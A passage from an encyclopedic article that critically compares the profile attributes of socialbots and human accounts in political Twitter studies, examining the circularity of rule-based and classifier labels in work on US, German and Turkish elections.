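# Profile differences between socialbots and human accounts in political Twitter discussions

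## Socialbots and the public profile attributes that studies compare

Twitter, launched in 2006 and now called X, is a social network where people publish short posts and follow other accounts. For years, the platform let outside programs post, repost and follow through a public interface, which made it almost as easy for software to run an account as for a person. Many such programs have taken part in politics. Researchers have reported automated accounts that smeared candidates, flooded protesters' hashtags or made a politician look more popular than he was. Since about 2010, many studies have examined how to tell these accounts from those of people.

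Part of that literature looks at an account's public profile, which includes a picture, a short self-description, the number of followers, the number of accounts followed and the date of joining. Profiles are easy to collect, and most of what they contain means the same in any language. If the profiles of automated accounts differed reliably from those of people, an ordinary reader could use them to spot a bot, but studies disagree on whether they do. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers defined a bot and how they decided which accounts were bots. Most of the accounts they examined date from before 2023, so the findings describe Twitter as it was before then.

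### Socialbots, cyborgs and trolls

A socialbot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. It behaves like a person's account, posting, reposting, following and sometimes replying. The word "bot" also covers programs that have no account, and so no profile to compare, such as crawlers, which copy web pages for search engines and the like. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, point out that the often-repeated estimate that bots make up over half of web traffic refers largely to crawlers.

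Researchers disagree on whether a socialbot must imitate a person. The one-word spelling comes from computer security, where *The Socialbot Network* (Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2011) defined a socialbot as one that passes itself off as human, which distinguishes it from spambots and from accounts that openly post the weather. Social scientists tend to write "social bot" as two words and use it more loosely, though their definitions often include imitation too. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014), whose definition later authors have often borrowed, describes a program that produces content, interacts with people and tries to emulate their behaviour. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 103 papers, found definitions with and without imitation, and proposed reserving the word "social" for bots that imitate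 people. Under that proposal, a spam account that sends out hundreds of near-identical messages is a bot on social media but not a social bot.

Other definitions of bots do not require them to imitate people. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, define bots as totally or partially automated accounts, because automation is an objective criterion and the ability to pass for a person is a more subjective one. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) likewise starts from control by software and treats emulation as something only some bots do. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, list eighteen academic definitions from 2016 to 2024. Only five of these mention imitating or impersonating people, and Ng and Carley's own definition does not.

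How a study defines socialbots affects its comparison of profiles. If researchers include only accounts that imitate humans convincingly, they should expect small differences, because they have selected accounts that look human. Including all automated accounts also brings in news feeds and joke generators, some of which say in their bios that they are bots. The study may then find large differences that don't help detect bots designed to pass as human.

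A cyborg is an account that mixes automated posting with posting by a person. A typical case is someone who writes a few posts a week and has a program publish headlines from a news site the rest of the time. Researchers have not agreed on how much automation makes an account a cyborg. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether a person who merely schedules posts in advance should count, and whether a broadcaster's account with occasional human oversight is a cyborg or a bot. They also mention people who lent their real profiles to political software during the 2017 British general election. Comparing profiles could not reveal this automation, because the profiles were genuine and only the posting was automated. Definitions that include partial automation, such as the one in *Social Bots* (Grimme, Preuss and colleagues, 2017), classify many cyborgs as bots. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025)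 notes that the same cyborg can look automated in one period and human in another, so a detector may classify it as a bot one month and not the next.

A troll is an account that a person operates under a false identity. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) excludes trolls from the social bots for that reason, even when they are malicious. Gorwa and Guilbeault observe that press coverage of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose paid staff posted under invented names, used "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably. The two are easy to confuse from their profiles because both have invented names and photographs and may be only weeks old. A profile attribute that reveals a false identity therefore does not necessarily show that software runs the account.

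### What the attributes record

The profile image is the picture beside an account's name. The simplest measure is whether the owner has uploaded a picture or kept the platform's default image. Bots are usually expected to differ from human accounts because an operator with five hundred accounts would have to find five hundred pictures, whereas someone with a single account wants friends to recognise it. Grimme and colleagues describe a simple bot that replies to posts on a chosen topic. It takes about thirty lines of code and less than an hour to write, and most of the effort goes into setting up the account and its access to Twitter. An operator in a hurry would leave the rest of the profile blank, although Boshmaf and colleagues noted that a program can also gather attractive photographs from the web.

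The bio is a short text in which account owners describe themselves. Studies may record whether there is one, how long it is or which words it contains. Bios are left empty for the same reason that default images are left in place, which is that nobody took the trouble to change them. But harmless bots often identify themselves as bots in their bios, so a sample full of weather services and automated poets may well have fuller bios than a sample of people, while a sample of spam accounts may well have emptier ones.

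The follower count is the number of accounts that follow an account, and it roughly measures the account's potential audience. Owners cannot set it directly, because others have to decide to follow. People have little reason to follow an account that repeats itself or advertises at them, so researchers expect bots to have fewer followers than humans. This reasoning is weaker when the followers are themselves bots. Cresci and colleagues mention bots used only to follow a brand or public figure in large numbers, and an operator could also use them to follow other bots.

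Mean follower counts can mislead because a few accounts have enormous numbers of followers. If nine human accounts have 100 followers each and a tenth has 100,000, their mean is 10,090, which is far from the count of any of them, while their median, or middle value, is 100. Compared with ten bots that have 500 followers each, the humans have about twenty times as many followers by the mean but only a fifth as many by the median. A study that gives only means may therefore show little more than whether its sample included a celebrity or a newspaper. Medians are more useful for comparing follower counts, and the same goes for following counts and ratios.

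The following count is the number of accounts that an account follows. Older studies and Twitter's own data call these accounts "friends", whether or not they follow back. Unlike the follower count, the following count is under the owner's direct control, and software can easily raise it. Bots that seek an audience are therefore likely to follow many accounts. Other bots don't need to. For example, the bot that Grimme and colleagues built finds posts to answer by monitoring Twitter's public stream, which doesn't require following anyone.

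Account age is the time between an account's creation and the day researchers collected its data. One would expect bots to be younger than human accounts, because operators can create them shortly before an election and the platform suspends some before they grow old. But operators can also keep accounts dormant and activate them when a campaign begins. Age affects other profile numbers too. Older accounts have had longer to collect followers, so a difference in follower counts between two groups may come from a difference in age. Ages are also hard to compare across studies from different years. A dataset from 2009, for example, can contain no account older than four years, since Twitter itself was no older.

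### The following-to-follower ratio

The following-to-follower ratio is the number of accounts a user follows divided by the user's number of followers. An account that follows 150 others for every 100 followers has a ratio of 1.5. The case for using the ratio to detect bots goes back to Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, who set out to classify Twitter accounts as humans, bots or cyborgs in *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts* (2012).

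Chu and colleagues start from the fact that an account's posts reach its followers, so a spammer's bot with no followers has no audience. To gain followers, the bot follows many people, at random or by keyword, in the hope that some will follow back. Many Twitter users regarded following back as a courtesy, and some did it without looking at who had followed them, but most people do not respond. Suppose a bot follows 1,000 people and one in ten follows back. Its ratio of accounts followed to followers is then 10. Ties between people tend to be mutual, which should keep their ratios near 1. Celebrities have ratios far below 1. Chu and colleagues give the example of the singer Justin Timberlake, who at the time had 1,645,675 followers and followed 39 accounts.

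To put all accounts on one scale, they defined "account reputation" as followers divided by the sum of followers and friends, which gives a value from 0 to 1. If the ratio of friends to followers is *r*, the reputation is 1/(1 + *r*), so equal counts give 0.5 and a ratio of 1.5 gives 0.4. Reputation still works for an account with no followers, where the ratio would require division by zero. Some papers instead divide followers by friends, and a reader who misses this will take a finding for its opposite.

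The same article contains the main objection. Twitter limited how far an account's friends could outnumber its followers, and more advanced bots adapted by unfollowing accounts that did not follow back within a certain time. The bot in the example would unfollow 900 accounts and have 100 friends and 100 followers left, a ratio of exactly 1. Grimme and colleagues recommend this procedure to anyone building a bot that should look human.

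A high ratio of accounts followed to followers also doesn't necessarily indicate a bot. *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* (2010), an earlier version of the article, cites work by Krishnamurthy and colleagues that grouped Twitter users by the same two counts. Accounts that followed many users but had few followers went into a group called "miscreants and evangelists". Evangelists are people, and a campaign volunteer who follows every voter in the district can have the same profile as a spambot. So can a newcomer who has followed a hundred politicians without telling anyone about the account. A high ratio is evidence only that an account has sought more attention than it has received.

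### Where the labels come from

To compare bots with people, researchers must first label each account "bot" or "human". Outside researchers cannot check these labels directly because, as Gorwa and Guilbeault point out, they lack the IP addresses, sign-in emails and browser fingerprints that Twitter holds. They have instead relied on rules, classifiers, human judges and outside knowledge.

In rule-based classification, the researcher sets thresholds in advance, for instance by counting any account with a ratio above 1.5 and more than ten posts a day as a bot. Anyone can inspect and repeat the rules. But they guarantee a difference between the groups in whatever attributes they use, so comparing the groups on those attributes afterwards is circular.

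A classifier is a program that learns from accounts with known labels and then labels new ones. It usually gives each account a bot score, and the researcher chooses the score above which an account counts as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, cite two studies that used the classifier Botometer with cut-offs of 0.43 and 0.76. An account that scored 0.6 would count as a bot in the first study and a human in the second. Classifiers may also use profile attributes as inputs. *Sifting Robotic from Organic Text* (2015) lists follower numbers and account age among the usual inputs, and warns that sophisticated bots can make these inputs less reliable by imitating people.

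Human judges can label accounts as bots or people by inspecting them. For their 2012 article, Chu and colleagues usually read 60 or more posts per account. They took original and specific writing as a sign of a person, and duplicate posts, spam links or bursts of mass following as signs of a bot. They discarded doubtful cases and ended with 2,000 accounts of each kind. They also looked at the profile and the numbers of followers and friends, so their labels are not fully independent of the ratio they later compared. Gorwa and Guilbeault also cite evidence that people are not particularly good at recognising bots.

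Outside knowledge is evidence that does not depend on how the account looks, such as a researcher's purchase of the account from a seller, a platform's announcement that it removed the account, or the owner's statement about who runs it. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser took the official accounts of German and American legislators as human and drew most of their bots from a public directory of bots. Such labels are the most reliable available, but the accounts are seldom typical. Cresci and colleagues object to tests on famous people's accounts because staff often run these through dedicated software. Proof that an account is fake also does not prove that it is automated, because people run fake accounts as trolls.

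### Base rates and false positives

Every labelling method produces some errors. A false positive is a person's account labelled "bot", and a false negative is a bot labelled "human". The damage from false positives depends on the base rate, the share of accounts in a discussion that really are bots.

Imagine a classifier that catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people, and apply it to 1,000 accounts:

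| Base rate | Bots flagged | People flagged | People among all flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| 15% | 120 | 85 | 41% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 70% |

The classifier performs equally well in every row, but the share of bots among the accounts changes, and so does the probability that an account labelled a bot is one. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser use this point to criticize tests on datasets with roughly equal numbers of bots and people, and they assume that 15% of accounts on Twitter as a whole are bots. The share may differ in political discussions. Ng and Carley suggest treating about 20% as normal for an event and a higher share as a sign that bot operators have taken an interest, though their shares come from a classifier and include any false positives it produced.

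When a detection method mislabels people as bots, the effect on a profile comparison depends on which people it mislabels. If it picks them roughly at random, they add ordinary profiles to the bot group, and the two groups look more alike than they are. If it picks them because they follow many accounts or have no picture, the bot group looks more unusual than the real bots are. In a discussion with few bots, the second error could produce most of the reported difference.

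## Political discussions in which fixed rules sorted the accounts

In 2017, Stieglitz and colleagues published a review of definitions and a second paper comparing bots with people in the discussion of the 2016 US presidential election. For the comparison, they sorted the accounts with fixed rules, one of which used the same follower and following counts that they then compared.

### The 2016 US presidential election

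From 31 October to 6 November 2016, the week before the US presidential election, Stieglitz and colleagues collected 6.5 million tweets containing "Hillary Clinton" or "Donald Trump". They wanted about 100 bots and 100 people for each day. The accounts were not labelled, so the researchers used a series of filters to select them.

| | To count as a bot | To count as a human |
|---|---|---|
| Verified by Twitter | no | no |
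| Followers | at least 500 | at least 500 |
| Posting software | anything without "Twitter" in its source address | Twitter's iPhone or Android app |
| Following-to-follower ratio | at least 1.5 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Tweets a day | at least 10 | at least 10 |
| Bio | no rule | does not contain "bot" |

Twitter gave verified status to accounts whose owners had proved their identity, so the first rule kept celebrities and news organisations out of both groups. The minimum of 500 followers was meant to select accounts with enough reach to influence people. The software rule relies on Twitter's label on each tweet, which named the program that sent it. Stieglitz and colleagues reasoned that running a bot from a phone is much harder than running one from a computer, so a phone app suggested a person. They took the idea behind the ratio rule from Chu and colleagues, who had found balanced ratios among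 people and high ones among bots.

The two groups then looked like this, with standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread around the mean) in brackets:

| | Bots (771) | Humans (693) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean followers | 1,242 (655) | 5,057 (7,279) |
| Mean accounts followed | 2,896 (1,372) | 5,023 (7,137) |
| Mean tweets a day | 25.2 (20.2) | 18.3 (11.3) |

On average, the humans had about four times as many followers as the socialbots. The standard deviation of the human follower counts is larger than their mean, which happens when a few accounts are far bigger than the rest, so a typical human account in the sample probably had well under 5,057 followers. Stieglitz and colleagues therefore used a rank-based test, which is less sensitive to a few huge accounts. The p-value was below .001, meaning that if the groups were really alike, chance would produce such a difference in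 fewer than one in a thousand samples.

That p-value is too low because the 771 "bots" are not 771 different accounts. The rules picked out 270 accounts over the week and counted an account again on each day it qualified, nearly three times on average. The bots posted 19,390 of the collected tweets, and dividing that by 771 gives 25.15, exactly the mean number of tweets a day in the paper, which confirms the repeat counting. Stieglitz and colleagues also drew the humans day by day, from a pool of 1,175 accounts, so some of the 693 may be repeats too. An account's follower count hardly changes overnight, so its second and third appearances add almost no information, yet the test treats each one as a new account. The difference in followers is so large that it would probably remain significant after a correction, but where it came from is a more serious question.

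### The ratio gap

The comparison of ratios is circular because the rules used the ratio to sort the accounts. An account could be classed as a bot only if its ratio was at least 1.5, and as a human only if its ratio was at most 1.05, so the bots necessarily followed more accounts relative to their followers. The same gap would appear in a collection of tweets that contained no bots, as long as some people with high ratios posted through unofficial software.

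Stieglitz and colleagues noted that their results matched those of Chu and colleagues, but the match is weak support. Chu and colleagues had labeled accounts partly by their follower and friend counts. The 2017 rules turned their finding about the ratio of friends to followers into a threshold, which then reproduced the finding. Such a threshold also misses many bots. In Chu and colleagues' data, around 60% of bots had fewer followers than friends. The other 40% or so had at least as many followers as friends, so the 2017 rule could not have classified them as bots.

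Only the rule about posting software bears directly on whether a program runs the account, and even that rule can misclassify people. Chu and colleagues found that 87% of bot tweets came from automated tools, while about 70% of human tweets came from Twitter's website or mobile devices. The tools that people used most also included desktop programs such as Echofon and Seesmic. Someone who used such a program to argue about the election all day, and who followed 900 accounts while 600 followed back, would have been classified as a bot in the 2016 data.

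Contrary to the usual expectation, the bots followed fewer accounts than the humans did, 2,896 against 5,023. Twitter's limit on following explains much of this difference and part of the gap in follower counts.

### Twitter's following limit and the follower gap

Twitter introduced the limit on following in August 2008 to discourage spammers from following people indiscriminately. Anyone could follow up to 2,000 accounts, but following more required enough followers. Twitter never published the exact requirement. Ghosh, Korlam and Ganguly describe the most widely accepted guess in *The Effects of Restrictions on Number of Connections in OSNs*. Under this "10% rule", an account past the threshold could follow at most 1.1 times as many accounts as followed it. They checked the rule against one million profiles they collected in October and November 2009. About 6.7% of the accounts followed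 more than 2,000 others, and fewer than 0.4% of the whole sample broke the rule. Several of those accounts were older than the limit.

In October 2015 Twitter raised the threshold to 5,000, according to Engadget's *Twitter raises its follow limit to 5,000 users* (2015) and BetaNews' *Now you can follow up to 5,000 people on Twitter* (2015). The higher threshold should therefore have applied in November 2016. A Twitter help page archived in August 2016 still gives 2,000, but it was probably out of date. A later copy of Twitter's *Help with follow limits*, from September 2018, gives 5,000 and adds that the required ratio "is not published".

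The election data also rule out the lower threshold of 2,000. Even under the more generous of the two versions that Ghosh and colleagues discuss, that threshold would have stopped an account with a ratio of 1.5 or more from following more than about 2,140 others. The bots in the study followed 2,896 accounts on average.

Stieglitz and colleagues mention Twitter's limit on following but do not consider its effect on their comparison. Under their rules, an account can be a bot only if it follows at least 1.5 times as many accounts as follow it. Under Twitter's 10% rule, an account that follows more than 5,000 others can follow at most 1.1 times as many accounts as follow it. No account can meet both conditions, so the two rules together imply that a bot can follow at most 5,000 accounts and have at most about 3,333 followers (5,000 / 1.5).

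The humans had no such ceiling because their ratio was at most 1.05, which is always within the limit. A human account could have 50,000 followers and follow 50,000 people. The bots' ceiling does not depend on the exact figure of 1.1, since any maximum ratio below 1.5 gives the same result. If Twitter instead allowed accounts to follow 5,000 people plus a tenth of their follower count, the ceiling would rise only to about 3,570 followers.

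The published figures fit this well. The bots' mean plus three standard deviations is about 3,200 followers, just under the ceiling. The average human had more followers than the ceiling allowed any bot to have, and also followed slightly more than 5,000 accounts, the point at which the limit would stop a bot.

The ratio rule pushes in the same direction below the ceiling. Among accounts that follow 2,000 others, a bot can have at most 1,333 followers and a human must have at least 1,905. For a bot to have more followers than a human, it would have to follow at least 1.43 times as many accounts. Automated accounts may well attract fewer followers than people do, which may explain some of the gap of 3,815, but the comparison can't separate that part from the part the rules created.

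Stieglitz and colleagues also asked whether tweeting more brings followers. Among the bots, each additional tweet in the week was associated with 0.41 more followers, and the researchers concluded that a bot gains a new follower with almost every second tweet. But the analysis compared different accounts and did not track any account over time, so it cannot show that tweets bring in followers. Tweeting also explained only 0.6% of the variation in follower counts. Among the humans there was no significant relation.

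### People who fit neither rule

A bot needed a following-to-follower ratio of at least 1.5 and a human one between 0.95 and 1.05, so people with other ratios, of whom there may be many, could not enter the human group. The median user in the Twitter sample for *The Production and Consumption of Social Media* (2021) had 266 followers and followed 524 accounts. The median number of followers per account followed was 0.52, or a following-to-follower ratio of about 1.9. Only a quarter of the users had more followers than accounts they followed. These users were not a sample of people discussing an election, and the figures may have shifted since 2016, but they suggest that a ratio above 1.5 is ordinary. More than half of the sample would also have failed the 500-follower minimum.

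The humans in the election study were therefore unusual. They were very active, had at least 500 followers, and had almost equal follower and following counts. First Draft's guide for journalists, *How to spot a bot (or not)*, lists a ratio close to 1 as a warning sign because it may come from accounts agreeing to follow each other. Its example is an account with 5,001 followers that follows 5,003. The average human in the election study had 5,057 followers and followed 5,023.

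Balanced follower and following counts don't reliably show whether an account is a bot or a human, because bots can keep them level by unfollowing accounts and people can do so by trading follows. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) describe "follow trains", in which political activists follow one another to gain followers quickly. They note that some researchers had labelled accounts as bots because the accounts appeared to have joined a follow train. A campaigner who joined one could therefore count as a human in the election study and a bot in another. Gallwitz and Kreil call the rules that bot studies use "crude and questionable heuristics".

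### A German state election in 2017

Brachten, Stieglitz and colleagues (2017), in *Strategies and Influence of Social Bots in a 2017 German state election*, combined rules with a classifier and human judges. They studied the election of 14 May 2017 in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, and collected 182,995 tweets by 33,481 accounts between 23 April and 21 May. The first filter was BotOrNot, the earlier name of the classifier Botometer. Accounts with a bot score of at least 0.7 out of 1 moved on to the second filter, a list of six signs:

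- whether the account was verified
- how often it tweeted
- its follower-to-following ratio
- its language
- its creation date
- its profile picture

An account earned one point for each bot-like sign and needed five points to pass this stage. Brachten and colleagues list the signs but not the cut-off for each, so nobody could repeat this step exactly. If being unverified earned a point, almost every account started with one and could look normal on only one of the other five signs, which include the ratio, the creation date and the picture, and still pass. A bot with an old account and a photograph of a person would have failed.

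Two coders then read the remaining accounts. They looked for original writing, jokes, irony and conversations with friends, and judged whether the profile was personal and whether the followers looked suspicious. An account counted as a bot only if both coders called it one. The coders nearly always agreed, with a kappa of 0.93 (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance and has a maximum of 1).

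Brachten and colleagues ended up with 61 bots, or 0.18% of the accounts. They contrast this with an estimate of 15% for the 2016 US presidential election, and suggest that bot operators had less interest in a regional, German-language vote. That may be true, but applying three filters in a row would also produce a small number. The imaginary classifier of the previous section catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people. Three such tests, if independent, would together catch only 51% of the bots. They would also wrongly flag about 33 of 33,481 people, where a single test would flag about 3,350. The real filters overlapped, since the classifier, the list and the coders all considered the profile to some extent, so they probably caught more bots than three independent tests would and removed fewer false positives.

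To look for bots that the first two filters had missed, the coders also read 50 accounts chosen at random from the rest. The sample was so small that even if all 50 had been people, up to about 6% of the remaining accounts, or some 2,000, could still have been bots, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size). Brachten and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have mislabelled bots as people and people as bots, and that BotOrNot might not recognise German bots.

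The study compared how bots and human accounts posted but did not report their average follower counts, account ages or pictures. Most differences in these features would have been circular, because an account had to show nearly all of the signs to be classified as a bot. The most active bot posted 96 tweets in the collection, all about the themes of the right-wing populist party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). It had 1,081 followers and followed 1,024 accounts, a following-to-follower ratio of 0.947.

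Under the rules for the US election, this account would not have been classified as a bot, because its ratio was far below 1.5. It would not have been classified as human either, though following three more accounts would have been enough to meet that rule. It also shows that two coders can judge a profile to be automated, rightly or wrongly, even when it looks balanced.

Few of the other German bots posted enough to meet the US rules, which required ten tweets in a day. The 61 bots posted 336 tweets in total over four weeks, about as many per account as the human users did. The two studies, by overlapping groups of researchers and about elections six months apart, thus used "bot" for accounts that behaved very differently.

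### Journalists' checklists

In 2017 journalists and investigators also began to publish rules to help readers spot bots, often based on the same account features. That August the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published DFRLab's *#BotSpot*, a list of twelve clues. The three main ones are activity, anonymity and amplification. An account is suspicious if it posts constantly, gives no personal details and mostly repeats other people's posts. Other clues include a missing or stolen profile picture and a handle made of random letters and digits. The list omits the following-to-follower ratio, which the US study relied on heavily.

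The lab considered 72 posts a day suspicious, which is one post every ten minutes for twelve hours, and 144 highly suspicious. It thought the threshold used by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, more than 50 posts a day, was too low. One of the lab's example accounts had posted 203,197 times in 288 days, about 705 a day. Its profile picture showed the cathedral in Florence, so a check for the default image would not have flagged it.

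The lab's list came with two conditions that the academic rules lacked: no single clue is enough, and the clues describe how an account behaves at a given time. One account the lab describes averaged 789 posts a day in late 2016, fell silent for a month, and came back with fewer posts and more original writing. The lab said the account had behaved like a bot until mid-November, but would not say it still was one. The US study labeled accounts day by day but treated the label as a fact about the account itself.

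Another of its examples shows why the ratio would have been a poor guide. In August 2017 an account with 76 followers attacked an American news outlet, and the post drew more than 23,000 retweets and likes. The account followed nobody, so it had the lowest possible ratio, the kind that Chu and colleagues associated with celebrities. The mismatch between an almost idle account and an enormous response gave the operation away, as did the fact that many of the accounts behind the response posted the same things.

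Other guides offered less evidence. BuzzFeed News' *Twitter Bots Are Trying To Influence You* compared several accounts that seemed automated with only one real person's account, so it could not show how much human accounts vary. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, published a walk-through of a suspected bot in the German federal election debate and warned that professionally made bots tend to have profile pictures. DFRLab, in *Human, Bot or Cyborg?*, told readers not to take its method as absolute proof.

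Wrongly labelling accounts as bots can hurt real people. Channel 4's *How Twitter users were wrongly labelled as Russian bots* describes a 2018 case in which British newspapers, after a government briefing, singled out two accounts in stories about Russian propaganda, and some called them bots. Both owners denied it and appeared on camera to show that they were people.

### What fixed rules are still good for

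Rules are useful for deciding which accounts a person should look at first. The German study's filters reduced 33,481 accounts to a number that two coders could handle. The filters need to be loose, because coders can correct false positives but will almost certainly never see a bot that the filters removed.

Rules also work better on groups than on single accounts. DFRLab points out that some people never upload a picture, so one account with the default image means little, whereas a list of retweeters made up almost entirely of such accounts is a strong sign. In a guide for reporters, the Global Investigative Journalism Network similarly looks at the creation dates of accounts that promoted one party's candidates in the Mexican state of Puebla, and at accounts that follow the same unrelated users in a similar order. A person's account might share a creation date with a bot by chance, but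 hundreds of accounts are unlikely to share a date, a posting pattern and a list of strangers to follow. These checks can reveal that accounts are working together, but not necessarily that software runs them, because trolls can coordinate too.

Readers can also work out what a published rule does. They can calculate the ceiling of 3,333 followers from a few lines in the US paper, without the data. Knowing the rules also suggests a better design, in which Stieglitz and colleagues would have sorted both groups by posting software alone and then compared their ratios. The software group would still have contained some people who used unofficial programs, but its ratio could have been higher than, lower than, or the same as that of the phone users.

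## Political discussions in which a classifier sorted the accounts

A classifier uses far more features than the handful of thresholds that sorted accounts in the study of the 2016 US election. A single profile attribute therefore rarely decides an account's label, which makes profile comparisons based on those labels less circular. The remaining circularity is harder to trace, because nobody can work out a limit on followers from a classifier with a thousand inputs.

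### How an account becomes a bot score

Researchers at Indiana University released BotOrNot in May 2014 and later renamed it Botometer. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*, describe it as a public service that evaluates how similar a Twitter account is to the known characteristics of social bots. Its makers explain the procedure in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*. For each account, the program fetched up to 200 recent tweets by the account and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned it. From these and the profile it computed 1,150 features in six groups, which cover:

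- the account's own profile data
- the accounts it interacts with
- the networks that its retweets, mentions and hashtags form
- the timing of its posts
- their wording
- their emotional tone

The profile group covers nearly every attribute that studies of socialbots compare. These include whether the account still has the default image, its age in days, the lengths of its name and bio, the number of digits in its name, and its follower and following counts. The program also records the ages, follower counts and bio lengths of the accounts that the account retweets or mentions, and of those that retweet or mention it.

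The makers' initial training examples were 16,000 human accounts and about 15,000 bots that an earlier team had caught with honeypots, decoy accounts set up to attract spammers. The program used these examples to build a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an account has more than a certain number of followers, and ends in a verdict. The bot score combines the trees' verdicts into a number between 0 and 1.

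The developers then tested the program on 3,000 newer, active accounts, 300 from each tenth of the score range, which four volunteers labelled by hand. The old honeypot bots mostly scored around 0.9, but the newer bots clustered around 0.6. A researcher who sets a high cut-off to be safe will therefore catch the crude bots but miss many of the better disguised ones.

A score is also easy to misread as a probability. The first training set had about as many bots as people. Suppose that in such a mix, three in four accounts scoring 0.75 are bots. In a discussion where only 15% of accounts are bots, an account with the same score would have about a 35% chance of being one.

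BotHunter, which Carley developed with a colleague, works similarly. Ng and Carley describe it as a tiered random forest in which each tier uses more data about the account than the one before. They count an account as a bot if it scores above 0.7, a cut-off from earlier work on how stable the scores are over time. Many other studies use 0.5.

### The circularity that remains

The US rules almost guaranteed that bots would have fewer followers than humans. With Botometer's labels, bots can have more, fewer or the same number, but the profile still has a large influence on the score. When Botometer's developers trained it on one group of features at a time, the profile features did best, with an AUC above 0.9, compared with 0.95 for all the features together. (AUC is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is guessing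 and 1 is perfect.)

The training labels already introduce some circularity. The volunteers looked at profile appearance among other things, and the makers mention a stock profile image as an obvious flag. If volunteers treat such images as a sign of a bot, the program learns to do the same, and a later finding that bots tend to have them partly repeats what the volunteers assumed. The volunteers were also not very consistent. Pairs of them agreed on 75% of the accounts they both labelled, with a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.93 for the two German coders on accounts already filtered twice.

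A difference that contradicts the training examples is harder to explain by circularity. When Botometer's makers grouped accounts by behaviour, one high-scoring group consisted of very active spam accounts with few followers. If a study finds that the accounts Botometer labels as bots have many followers, real bots may have built up large audiences, or Botometer may have labelled newspapers and politicians as bots.

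### The Turkish referendum of 2017

Bulat (2018), in *If It Acts Like a Bot and Talks Like a Bot*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, found a difference of this kind. Bulat repeated Stieglitz and colleagues' US comparison for Turkey's 2017 constitutional referendum on whether to introduce an executive presidency. Earlier comparisons had covered only Western countries. Bulat argued that social media matters more to governments that control the press, and that such governments have reason to run bots for years and let them gather followers. Bulat therefore expected bots that supported the constitutional changes to have more followers than any other group.

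The data covered 262,834 accounts and about 1.1 million tweets from eight campaign hashtags in the last week before the vote. Because most tweets were in Turkish, Bulat used the version of the score that ignores wording and emotional tone. That version uses only four of the six groups of features, so the profile counts for more than it does in the score for English accounts.

BotOrNot could score 200,408 of the accounts. Bulat counted those with a score of at least 75% as bots, which gave 923, and those with at most 25% as humans, which gave 137,335. The remaining 62,150 accounts, nearly a third of those scored, were left out. Excluding these doubtful cases reduces mislabelling, but it also widens the contrast between the groups and would leave out the newer bots that cluster around 60%.

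Two native speakers then sorted the bots and a random sample of the humans by their attitude to the referendum. Bulat drew 250 accounts from each of the four resulting groups.

| | Mean followers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Approving bots | 2,358 | 9,893 |
| Opposing bots | 2,764 | 27,098 |
| Approving humans | 257 | 461 |
| Opposing humans | 449 | 1,688 |

In Turkey, the bots had five to eleven times as many followers as the humans, depending on the groups compared, whereas in the US result humans had about four times as many as bots. However, none of the differences that Bulat tested was statistically significant, and Bulat concluded that approving bots were mostly human-like in their number of followers.

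The standard deviations explain most of this. The standard deviation for opposing bots is almost ten times their mean, so a few very large accounts must dominate the mean. One account with about 430,000 followers, among 249 with hardly any, would by itself produce a standard deviation of that size and contribute about 1,700 of the mean of 2,764. If a different random sample of 250 bots missed that account, the mean would fall by more than half. Bulat gives no medians, so the typical bot in the sample may have had no more followers than the typical human.

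To test significance, Bulat shuffled the group labels at random 5,000 times and recalculated the differences in means each time. In 95% of the shuffles, the difference was between about −2,375 and 2,352. The approving bots averaged about 2,100 more followers than the approving humans and 1,900 more than the opposing ones, and both gaps fall inside that range.

But Bulat used one range for every comparison, and its width suggests that each shuffle mixed all 1,000 accounts. Based on the published standard deviations, mixing all four groups should give a range of roughly ±2,500, and shuffling only the approving bots and approving humans about ±1,250. The gap of 2,100 between those two groups is well outside the narrower range. The huge accounts among the opposing bots therefore probably helped make that gap look like chance.

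Even if one accepts the test, it does not show that the bots resembled humans. A non-significant result can mean that the groups are alike or that the sample could not have detected a difference. Here a gap of 2,300 followers would have been non-significant, although the approving humans averaged only 257 followers. To claim resemblance, a study has to say beforehand how large a difference it would consider negligible and then show that the real difference is very probably smaller, which these figures do not do.

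A similar problem affects Bulat's analysis of followers and retweets. Among bots, accounts with more followers had slightly more retweets, with a correlation of 0.13. Among humans, the correlation was 0.08 and not significant. Bulat treats the two groups as behaving differently, but samples of about 500 are too small to distinguish the two correlations.

Bulat also could not score about a quarter of the accounts, because BotOrNot evaluates an account as it stands on the day of the request. By then, 12% of the whole collection had become private, owners had deleted 9.1%, Twitter had suspended 2.4%, and 0.3% had no tweets left. The suspended accounts number about 6,300, nearly seven times the 923 bots in the analysis. Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons, but some of these were probably bots, and the ones it caught early may have had few followers. If so, the comparison covered bots that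 had avoided suspension and would have had time to build up an audience.

### Seven events between 2018 and 2021

Ng and Carley applied BotHunter to about 200 million users in seven English-language and international discussions from 2018 to 2021. Four were political: several Asian elections, the Canadian election of 2019, the US election of 2020, and the American campaign to lift pandemic restrictions. Two were about superhero films and one was about the coronavirus.

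| | Bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Mean followers | 1,268 | 4,164 |
| Mean accounts followed | 1,158 | 817 |
| Mean following-to-follower ratio | 4.73 | 4.44 |

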